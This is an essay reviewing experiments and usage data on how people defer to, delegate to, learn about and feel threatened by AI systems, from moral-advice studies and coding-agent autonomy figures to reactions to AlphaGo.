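In a study of 490 people in the UK, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) did not find that an AI was more persuasive when it had given good advice before. We would expect that effect if seeing good advice made people more willing to defer to an AI.

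Participants first judged an everyday dilemma on a 100-point scale that ran from the selfish option to the generous one. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants then had three exchanges with "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave useful advice to half of them and absurd advice to the other half. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful advice 38 on average and the absurd advice −33.

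Finally, everyone returned to the first dilemma and read advice about it, supposedly from the same AI. The advice argued for either the selfish or the generous option, and people saw the same sensible-looking texts whether the AI had earlier been useful or absurd. The selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option on average in both groups. The generous advice moved people about 6 points if the AI had been useful and 11 if it had been absurd, a difference that could be due to chance. The margins of error make it unlikely that a good record added more than about five points to the effect of the advice.

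Participants did notice the AI's record. Those who had used the useful version trusted it more and said they would be more willing to follow its advice. But good performance made no detectable difference to how far participants' preferences moved after they read the advice, although a survey alone would have led researchers to conclude that it increases reliance.

One possible reason is that the final advice itself showed people what the AI could do. People who had seen the absurd version rated the AI's quality at −33 before reading the final advice and about zero afterward, so one decent reply apparently undid most of the absurd version's effect.

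In another experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI was always useful beforehand and always recommended the selfish option. Some people got plausible reasons, some got only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and some got nonsense about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons were not detectably more persuasive. The nonsense moved people about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this last result and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

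This is a much easier standard to meet than the one in the Ethicist experiment, where people compared two replies side by side. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice normally sees only one reply. If Landes and colleagues are right, AI advice with no obvious flaws could then be about as persuasive as excellent AI advice.

The result also differs from those of the forecasting experiments, where people who had watched a model make errors became less likely to bet on it. Those people had to decide whether to bet on the model's next predictions before seeing them, while Landes and colleagues' participants could read the advice first. An AI's track record may matter more when people can't see its output before deciding whether to accept it.

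### Trusting the adviser less but following the advice anyway

In the Ethicist experiment, people were less likely to prefer the AI's reply when it was labeled as the AI's, but the label doesn't seem to make advice less persuasive. In an earlier experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice on six everyday dilemmas, supposedly from either ChatGPT or a human with a PhD in philosophy. The advice had much the same effect under both labels, although participants rated the human as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for the AI).

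*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same pattern among 6,896 people across 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian (aimed at the best overall consequences). But they still tended to shift their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties and rules).

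A study of how people behave when something is at stake had a similar result, at least for bad advice. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a human, while advice promoting honesty had no effect. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, people who knew the advice came from an AI behaved no differently from people who didn't.

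These results are compatible with the seven-point effect of the labels on preferences. In the Ethicist experiment, readers had both an AI's reply and a human's, and a reader who found the two about equally useful could use the labels to choose between them. Readers don't face that choice when there is only one adviser.

### Delegating a moral choice

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) let participants delegate a moral decision rather than just take advice on it. The decision was between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donations for one participant in ten. Half the participants could delegate to an AI and the other half to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome.

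In both experiments, most people kept the decision, but more people delegated to the AI than to the human. In the first, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with larger and more representative samples from Germany and the US, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human.

This only appears to conflict with the Ethicist experiment, where people chose the human nearly three-quarters of the time before reading any advice. The human there was an expert, while here it was a random stranger. People here were also choosing between a delegate and themselves.

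Superior performance can't explain the result, because Hüholt and Szech told participants nothing about how well the AI decided. Even so, about 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI in the first experiment said it would make a better decision, compared with one of the 27 who delegated to a human. But the AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the strangers whom people were reluctant to rely on.

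The second experiment suggests that some of this confidence was self-serving. Hüholt and Szech made the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others, and asked everyone how capable AI was of making such decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating on a five-point scale was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. Delegation to the AI was also more common when the donation was real (29.7% compared with 25.9%), while delegation to a human was less common.

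Hüholt and Szech interpret the difference in ratings as people talking themselves into a higher opinion of the AI so that they can avoid responsibility without feeling bad about it. The difference is small, and real stakes may have made people think harder about what an AI could do. But if their interpretation is right, it complicates much of the evidence on capability and control, because in surveys where people who think highly of AI also delegate more to it, the wish to delegate may have come first.

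Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, also found that people preferred to delegate decisions to an AI rather than to a human, especially when the decisions involved losses. They start from the observation that people delegate too little to other humans, and draw on research on two possible reasons: social risk (the chance that another person will let you down) and the control premium (what people will give up to keep a decision in their own hands). Delegating to an AI plausibly removes some of the social risk, since a machine's bad choice isn't a betrayal. In their third study, making the decision process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI, which would make sense if people mainly want reassurance about a human delegate's motives.

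The effect of framing a choice as a loss is less clear. When Hüholt and Szech asked people which of two donation vouchers to destroy, instead of which donation to make, delegation to the AI hardly changed (16.2% compared with 17.7%). However, *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance* reports that framing a task in terms of losses reduced people's aversion to AI help. When the task offered rewards, participants strongly preferred a human assistant, even after seeing evidence that the AI was better. The donation results may differ because the losses fell on charities, not on the participants.

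### Authority over moral decisions

Preferring an AI's reply after reading it is weak evidence of whether someone would accept the AI having authority to decide. A letter writer who prefers GPT-4's reply to Appiah's can still ignore both, which she couldn't do if the AI had that authority. In many of the cases that matter, such as the order of a transplant list, the AI's answer would also bind people who had no part in choosing it.

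Giving an AI authority also requires confidence in decisions it hasn't made yet, whereas people can judge advice one piece at a time, as Landes and colleagues' results suggest they do. The University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future. Such people could take its advice when they agreed with it and still have good reason to refuse it the final say.

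Direct evidence on machines making moral decisions is less favourable than the evidence on machines giving advice. Hüholt and Szech cite 2018 experiments by Bigman and Gray in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when those decisions led to good outcomes. The experiments used hypothetical cases and predate today's chatbots, and attitudes may have softened since.

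Delegating a donation gives up more control than taking advice, because participants couldn't reverse it. But it involved only one small decision about strangers, and more than 70% of participants chose to make it themselves even when the delegate was an AI.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an experiment that came closer to testing decision authority. More than 200 people in the UK and Germany considered whether a human or an AI should decide how to redistribute money. Over 60% chose the AI, although participants rated its decisions as less satisfying and less fair than a human's. Both options left the decision to someone else, so the result shows a willingness to replace one outside decision-maker with another. People might answer differently if choosing the AI meant giving up their own say.

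## Track records: how people learn what an AI can do and when they let it work alone

When someone lets an AI plan a trip or rewrite a program on its own, its past results are her best evidence of how well it will do. So it matters how quickly people learn from an AI's results, and whether they apply what they learn to the right tasks.

### How quickly people revise their opinion of an AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 US adults work with one AI assistant on three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Everyone did all three tasks, in varying order, for ten rounds each. In each round they answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct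 one. They then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time and rated their confidence in themselves.

At a given level of self-confidence, believing the AI was ten points more accurate went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. Ten more points of self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so part of the link could arise because liking automation leads people both to rate the AI highly and to delegate a lot.

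To see how fast people learned, Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. One way to represent a belief about accuracy is as a tally of imagined past results. Someone with the belief Beta(5, 5) thinks as if she had already seen the AI get five answers right and five wrong, so she expects it to be right half the time. If it then gets 8 out of 10 right, Bayes' rule adds the new results to the old tally:

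$$\frac{5 + 8}{10 + 10} = 0.65$$

Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. The estimated slope was 0.52, so the person in the example would move 0.52 × 0.15, or about 0.08, and stop near 0.58.

This could delay delegation for a long time. Suppose she thinks she would get 62% of the answers right herself, and the AI keeps getting 80% right. If she followed Bayes' rule, she would rate the AI above herself after about 7 answers. At the slower rate, she would need about 34. If she thought she was right 70% of the time, she would never rate the AI above herself, because moving 52% of the way from 50% to 80% would raise her estimate of its accuracy only to about 66%. These figures extrapolate well beyond the evidence, from a slope measured over ten rounds, but they illustrate how someone could keep a task from a better AI without being biased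 against machines.

The slope may exaggerate how slowly people change their opinion of an AI. How far someone should change her opinion depends on how firmly she held it. Biswas and colleagues estimated that firmness by asking people, before each task, what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Some replies were unusable, for example because they implied a right answer would lower the person's opinion of the AI. The figure of 0.52 comes from the 3,430 updates that passed the strictest checks, out of 7,200 rounds. Looser checks gave 0.47 to 0.49. Random error in the replies would probably pull all these slopes towards zero. The slope also averages over right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether people react more strongly to errors, as the forecasting experiments suggested.

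### Whether success in one task wins trust in another

Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, even between tasks as different as checking grammar and planning a trip. For every ten points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate on the next was three to four points higher. Some of this could reflect temperament, since some people rate everything generously. But the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left the earlier rating out of the statistical model. Temperament can't explain that, because the tasks came in random order.

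Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows only that a system does one thing well has some reason to expect it to do other things well. The mistake is to carry over too much, and some evidence suggests that people do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

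Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether carryover changes what people delegate. Their 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants learned that wind mattered most and that they could ignore temperature. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves. They studied 20 of the AI's past predictions for each crop and made ten practice predictions with feedback. Then, in ten paid rounds, they chose separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.

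In all four groups compared here, the AI was far better than most participants on the easy crop, with errors about a third as large as people's or smaller, so participants should nearly always have delegated that crop to it. They did so 46% of the time when the AI was also excellent on the hard crop, but only 35% of the time when it was worse than people on the hard crop. Delegation fell similarly, from 52% to 41%, in a second pair of groups, where random shocks to the crops' water needs were rarer but larger.

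In the second pair of groups, the AI's failures on the hard crop had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought it was on the easy one. But people still delegated the easy crop less, and they rated the AI as less reliable and trustworthy overall. A bad record on one task may therefore make people less willing to delegate another, even if they still think the AI does that other task well.

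The effect was sometimes reversed, with people delegating the hard crop more to an AI that was bad at the easy crop and excellent at the hard one than to an AI that was excellent at both. Erlei and colleagues' participants had little confidence in their own predictions for the hard crop, so dividing the work with an AI that had the opposite strengths may have seemed natural.

People also generalise selectively from what they see an AI do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people drew conclusions from a language model's maths answers about its physics, but not about its literature. People would reason the same way about a student, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that reasoning about AI this way causes much of the trouble people have in judging it.

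### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. A strong colleague solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak colleague solves 70% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives these conclusions after a single problem:

| What the colleague does | Chance that the colleague is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |
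| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |

Solving a hard problem and failing an easy one are the most informative results. This is sound reasoning about people, but it can mislead when applied to a system that finds different things difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit human projection, and model it as a mistake about difficulty:

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1 - \lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

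Here $\delta^{H}$ is how hard a task is for humans, $\delta^{A}$ is how hard it is for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}^{A}$ is how hard a person thinks it is for the AI. If $\lambda$ is 0, the person's estimate of how hard a task is for the AI doesn't depend on how hard it is for humans. If $\lambda$ is 1, she assumes the AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. In August 2023, ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average online participant. But it did no better on problems that people found easy than on those they found hard, and it did worse than people on the easy ones. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a random person's. When a problem was ten points harder for people, predictions fell by 6.5 points for the person and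 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied less on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but they still relied on it even though ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy.

They also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, as the table implies.

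Dreyfuss and Raux show, in a model where AI improves over time, that projection first delays adoption and then produces overuse. Suppose an insurance office's staff handle 95% of simple claims correctly and 50% of complex ones, while an early AI gets 70% of both right. The office should give the AI the complex claims straight away. But the manager sees it fail three simple claims in ten, which hardly any clerk would do, and concludes that it isn't very capable. She expects it to do even worse on complex claims, so she doesn't use it at all.

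The AI then improves until it gets 85% of both simple and complex claims right, and the manager finally tries it on complex ones. It does far better than her staff, so she concludes that it is exceptionally capable and must be almost perfect on simple claims. She gives it those too, and their error rate rises from 5% to 15%.

The manager in the model doesn't notice this, because feedback changes her estimate of how capable the AI is but never her assumption about which tasks are hard for it. The model therefore predicts that people will use the AI for everything or for nothing, even when dividing the work would be best.

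Real people were more flexible than the model predicts. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 delegation decisions and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. On easy problems, labelled blue, humans succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard ones, labelled green, humans succeeded 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. Some participants worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, while the others worked with a "black box" described in neutral terms. Participants then chose who should do ten final problems of each colour. Among those with the humanlike AI, 34% gave it every problem and 55% divided the work correctly, giving the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI. Among those with the black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. The model predicts that a person who projects will never divide the work this way.

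The colours sorted the problems by type, which probably helped, since problems at work don't come sorted. The humanlike version may also have increased trust for reasons unrelated to projection. Overusing the AI was a smaller mistake here than underusing it. Out of 20 final problems, dividing the work would bring 14.4 successes on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using humans for everything.

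If people do reason this way, an AI's success at something very hard for people will be especially persuasive and will lead them to expect too much of it. ChatGPT passed an exam on a Wharton MBA course when it could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person who heard only about the exam would have expected it to manage anything simpler. Success on a very hard task may therefore make people most willing to hand over ordinary tasks, even though it is little evidence of how well the AI does them. How much harm this does depends on the AI. If a newer system also beats people at the easy tasks, giving it everything may be correct, even if the person's reason is bad.

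Projection can also make people give up on a useful AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and prospective parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Three of its answers were useful and two were useless. For half the participants, the useless answers were misunderstandings a human might have, such as explaining where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. For the other half, they were stranger, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but the strange ones reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence on actual use comes from about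 20 people.

### Runs of success and failure

People may also draw conclusions from the order of an AI's successes and failures. Someone who sees it succeed five times in a row could expect another success or think a failure is due. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Some people believed the outcomes came from an AI's stock market predictions, some from a human's, and some from dice rolls. For each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success.

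After the fastest 5% and slowest 5% of participants were excluded, the share of people expecting another success was higher after runs of mostly successes than after runs of mostly failures, by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The small gap between the human and the AI could be due to chance in the simplest comparison, but it was clear in a more detailed model. The timing of the successes made little difference for the human or the AI, but people were less likely to expect another success from the dice if the earlier ones had come late in the run. Participants treated the AI's record much as they treated a person's, as a sign of skill. The record probably deserved less weight, because using five days of prices to predict whether a stock will rise the next day is close to guessing.

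Participants then chose whether an AI or a human should supply one last run for them to judge. Among those who had watched dice, 82% chose the AI, as did 82% of those who had watched a human, but only 57% of those who had watched the AI. Since Herold and colleagues had assigned people to sources at random, watching the AI must have made people less likely to choose it. Its runs contained as many failures as successes, which may have disappointed people who expected better. A wish for variety is a less likely explanation, because it should have led people who had watched the human to choose the AI more often than people who had watched dice.

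### What experienced users of a coding agent do

These experiments lasted minutes, and most people form their opinion of an AI over months. The best public evidence on long use comes from Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In early 2026 it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

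Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but instead of approving each step, they watch and step in when something goes wrong.

There is some truth to this, since a user who no longer approves each action has to interrupt the agent to stop it. But the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching closely, because much of the interrupting is ordinary collaboration. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of interruptions, users had received enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may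 also set harder tasks that need more input.

Anthropic's interruption rate is also measured per turn, and turns can get longer. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions each, interrupting 5% of turns means one interruption per 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns contain 20 actions each, interrupting 9% of turns means about one per 222. The experienced user would interrupt a larger share of turns but let more actions pass between interruptions.

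With automatic approval, then, the user gives up the chance to prevent an action but can still stop what comes next. This is often reasonable for code, because programmers can test the result and undo most mistakes. It works less well for an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend. Irreversible actions are rare so far. Anthropic estimates that they made up only 0.8% of agents' actions on its broader service for developers. But on that service, people were also less involved in more complex tasks, with some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

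It is also unclear whether people become more trusting with experience or whether more trusting people are the ones who keep using the product. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve everything automatically while the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session, the share using automatic approval would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use the product that much may have been more trusting from the start. Following the same users over time would separate the two explanations, but the published figures compare sessions by how experienced the user was.

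Better models don't seem to be the only reason people allow more autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without the jumps we would expect if each new model had immediately persuaded users to allow more autonomy. People may have built up trust through use, but gradual product improvements and more ambitious projects could also explain this growth. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have trusted the agent more, or it may have given them fewer reasons to step in.

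Later data show more clearly which decisions people keep. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the task let the agent do more at a time. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

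This result may differ from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which confident people delegated less, because delegating there meant giving up the whole answer. An expert using a coding agent can specify what she wants and check what she gets. People who know a subject may therefore be more willing to hand over the work but less willing to hand over the decision. The method could also explain part of the pattern, because the model judged expertise partly by how precisely people wrote their instructions, and precise instructions may let an agent work for longer.

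Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take an action but rejecting 39% of the plans it proposed. The 97% is hard to interpret because most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved them too. The rejected plans are better evidence that users were still making their own decisions.

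A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the agent not to ask again before running commands. Giving standing permission is closer to ceding decision authority than approving each action is, although the user can still withdraw the permission.

Anthropic published these figures to explain a change in the default settings. From 14 August, an automated check would review the agent's actions in new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen otherwise. This makes later usage data harder to interpret as a sign of trust, because a new user who never opens the settings, and who would have looked cautious before the change, now looks like someone who has chosen to let the agent work alone.

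## Machines shown to be better than humans: superiority as a threat

A programmer who lets a coding agent work alone benefits from its skill, but someone who hears that a machine can do her job better than she can may see it as a rival. Psychologists who study this reaction draw on research about how human groups see each other. They distinguish realistic threats to people's jobs, resources or safety from identity threats to what makes humans distinct. A retired poet who reads a good poem by a chatbot has no job to lose, but she may feel that writing poetry no longer sets people apart.

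### A robot said to outperform humans

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 US adults a four-minute video made to look like a documentary. It included real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after the elderly, followed by an interview with a robot. Some people saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes that copies the appearance of its engineer. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice. In a pilot with 85 people, viewers rated the android as more humanlike (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for NAO) but thought the two robots were about equally capable.

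The videos also differed in whether the robot and the narrator said that new robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or said only that the robots could do these things. Participants then rated five statements about realistic threat, such as that robots are causing job losses, and five about identity threat, such as that robotics is challenging what it means to be human. The statements were about robots in general, not the one in the video. Finally, participants rated their support for a US government robotics programme and for spending taxes on robotics research.

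| Robot and claim | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO, no comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Among people who saw the android, the claim of superiority raised ratings of both kinds of threat by about 0.4 standard deviations and reduced support for research by 0.82 points. Among people who saw NAO, the claim made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings. Yogeeswaran and colleagues found no overall effect of superiority across the two robots, although they had expected one.

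They suggest that when an android also outperforms people, neither looks nor ability separates humans from machines any more, while a high-performing NAO still seems like a tool under human control. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and the two robots differed in more than how human they looked. For example, viewers may have found the android less friendly or more repulsive.

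The result for research funding is less convincing than the results for threat. People who saw the superior android supported research about as much as people who saw NAO without any claim of superiority (5.12 and 5.21). The drop in support therefore depends on support having been fairly high among people who saw the android without that claim. People who felt more threatened supported research less, but a general dislike of robots could explain both.

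Participants in this experiment heard, partly from the robot itself, that it could outperform humans, but they never saw it do so. And someone who opposes public spending on robotics might still use a robot or let one make decisions.

### Selling AI as better than humans

Companies that advertise AI often make the same kind of claim as the video's narrator. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises four experiments on how consumers respond. Presenting AI as better than humans made people more likely to see it as a threat to humanity. They also thought less of the brand and were more likely to boycott it.

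People who were already highly anxious about AI responded badly to the claim, while less anxious people were neutral. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the damage to a brand could be anything from slight to serious.

The experiments also tested pairing the claim of superiority with a message that the AI was not conscious and that its advantages were limited to specific tasks. This message reduced the perceived threat and improved people's view of the company. Since it didn't withdraw the claim, part of the threat probably came from what people inferred from the claim. They may have assumed that an AI that beats humans at one thing will soon beat them at everything, or that it has aims of its own.

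Such a message is easier to give honestly about a program that reads X-rays than about a general-purpose chatbot, whose main selling point is that it can do many different things. The message also changes how people feel about the AI without changing what the AI can do, so a company could use it to reassure customers who had good reason to worry.

The association's example of risky advertising is Artisan, a San Francisco startup that promoted its AI sales agent with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* describes a furious public response, with some people online urging others to tear the billboards down. The company was still hiring people at the time, and one of its leaders said the slogan was mostly for attention. Artisan's *The AI sales org chart* says that the company retired the slogan in August 2026, and that the slogan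 had been about a category of work, such as sending mass emails, and never about humans at large. This explanation is close to the task-specific message in the experiments.

But the slogan combined two ideas: that the AI is better, and that employers should use it instead of people. A hospital could advertise a program that finds tumours better than its radiologists do without suggesting that the radiologists will lose their jobs. In *Complement or substitute*, Mou, Gong and Ding (2024) found that presenting AI as a substitute made people feel more threatened and resist it more, and that having the AI talk like a servant reduced the effect. Some of the hostility to "better than human" may therefore be hostility to replacing people.

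Companies that had nothing to do with the AI may suffer too. *How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* reports a survey and four experiments in which people who saw AI as a threat to human existence became more sceptical of marketing by hotels and travel companies. If feeling threatened by AI so easily changes how people respond to unrelated companies, a boycott is poor evidence of how they would treat the AI itself.

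### Losing to a machine at work

Losing to a robot at chess is more personal than hearing that robots can beat humans at it. Grundke (2023), in *Head and Heart*, tested how people respond when a machine appears to outperform them at a task. She expected those who lost to feel their status was threatened and so be less willing to work with the machine.

In the first experiment, 104 students in Germany joined a video call with NAO, the same type of robot as in the documentary. The student and the robot worked on 40 word puzzles in five rounds. They shared the goal of solving as many as possible, but whichever contributed more would get priority in a €25 prize draw.

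Grundke decided the results in advance, telling half the students that the robot had done better in four of the five rounds and the other half that they had. Students told they had lost also read that the institute should prefer robots to humans for this sort of work in the future, while students told they had won read the opposite.

The second experiment, with an online sample of 589 Germans, replaced the robot with an AI that had no body, in case NAO's cute appearance had made people more forgiving. Participants in both experiments rated their willingness to interact with the machine and the threat it posed to their status, such as whether it would soon have higher status at work than they did.

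| Experiment and apparent winner | Status threat (1–7) | Willingness to interact (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First, robot won | 3.64 | 4.51 |
| First, human won | 2.56 | 4.37 |
| Second, AI won | 2.96 | 4.79 |
| Second, human won | 2.39 | 4.12 |

Losing increased status threat in both experiments, but it didn't clearly make people less willing to work with the machine in either. In the first, willingness was about the same whoever won, although the sample was too small to rule out a drop of up to about 0.3 points after losing. In the second, people were clearly more willing to work with the AI if it had beaten them.

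The threat was mild. Even among participants who lost, average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, so on the whole they still rejected the idea that the machine would outrank them, though less firmly. In the first experiment, some of the increase may have come from reading that the institute should prefer robots, rather than from losing.

Perceived usefulness explains the results better than threat does. In the second experiment, people rated the AI's usefulness at 5.25 on average when it had won and 3.64 when it had lost. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with willingness to work with the AI, compared with 0.27 for status threat. The correlation with threat probably arises because an AI that does well seems both more useful and more threatening. This is more likely than people wanting to work with the AI because it threatened them. The published correlations imply that the link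 between threat and willingness falls to about 0.13 when usefulness is held constant.

This still doesn't prove that usefulness made people willing, because those who liked the idea of working with the AI may have rated it more useful for that reason.

NAO's superiority had no detectable effect on threat in the documentary experiment but a large one here. Losing to a machine yourself may be more threatening than hearing that humans in general would lose. Or the difference may come from the questions, which were about robots in general in one experiment and about this robot's status compared with the participant's in the other. The AI without a body also threatened participants' status, so a machine doesn't need to look like a person to do so.

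These experiments also had no group that lost to another person. A human colleague who won four rounds out of five might have been just as threatening. The participants had little reason to resist the machine, because the puzzles were repetitive and nobody's job was at risk. An accountant whose firm has just bought a program that does her work might answer differently.

Being willing to interact with an AI is also very different from ceding control to it, since someone could be happy to solve puzzles with an AI and still insist on checking its answers.

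### Reactions to AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. The match was a real and very public demonstration of the program's ability, and lifelong Go players were best placed to understand the result.

Many people found the AlphaGo match alarming. The 22 people interviewed about it for *Us vs. Them* (2017) spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and dreaded it as a potential threat to human existence. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cited news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of AI.

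This evidence can't show how much the match changed opinion. There were few interviews, and the news reports weren't based on a before-and-after survey like the Swiss one around the release of ChatGPT. Conn also mentions a British survey in which 60% of people feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. But that survey came out in the same week as the match, so it probably measured fears people already had.

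Some reactions were more enthusiastic. Gizmodo, citing the Korea Herald, reported that adults and children were flocking to academies to learn Go. An editorial in the same newspaper urged the country to pursue AI research. If anything, the interest in Go suggests that people still found the game worth playing after a machine had become better at it, which is different from adopting AI.

Professional players' moves provide much better evidence of what people did next. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later program that also plays better than any human, to score each move:

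$$\text{decision quality} = 100\% - (\text{win rate after the AI's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

If KataGo's preferred move would give a player a 60% chance of winning and her own move gives her 57%, her move scores 97%.

Decision quality had changed little in the 66 years before the match, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began departing from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was about 0.09 points worse. Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11. These changes are small for a single move, but they add up over the roughly 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, the part of the game the researchers studied.

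Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the AI's moves, but several tests suggest they did more than memorise. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21, which makes it practically impossible to memorise the right replies. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the AI's preferred line.

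It is less clear that watching AlphaGo win caused the improvement. Superhuman programs became available over the following year, so players could also study with them. The match may have persuaded players to take AI seriously, and the programs may then have taught them. Every professional lived through both events, so researchers can't use the records to separate the two effects.

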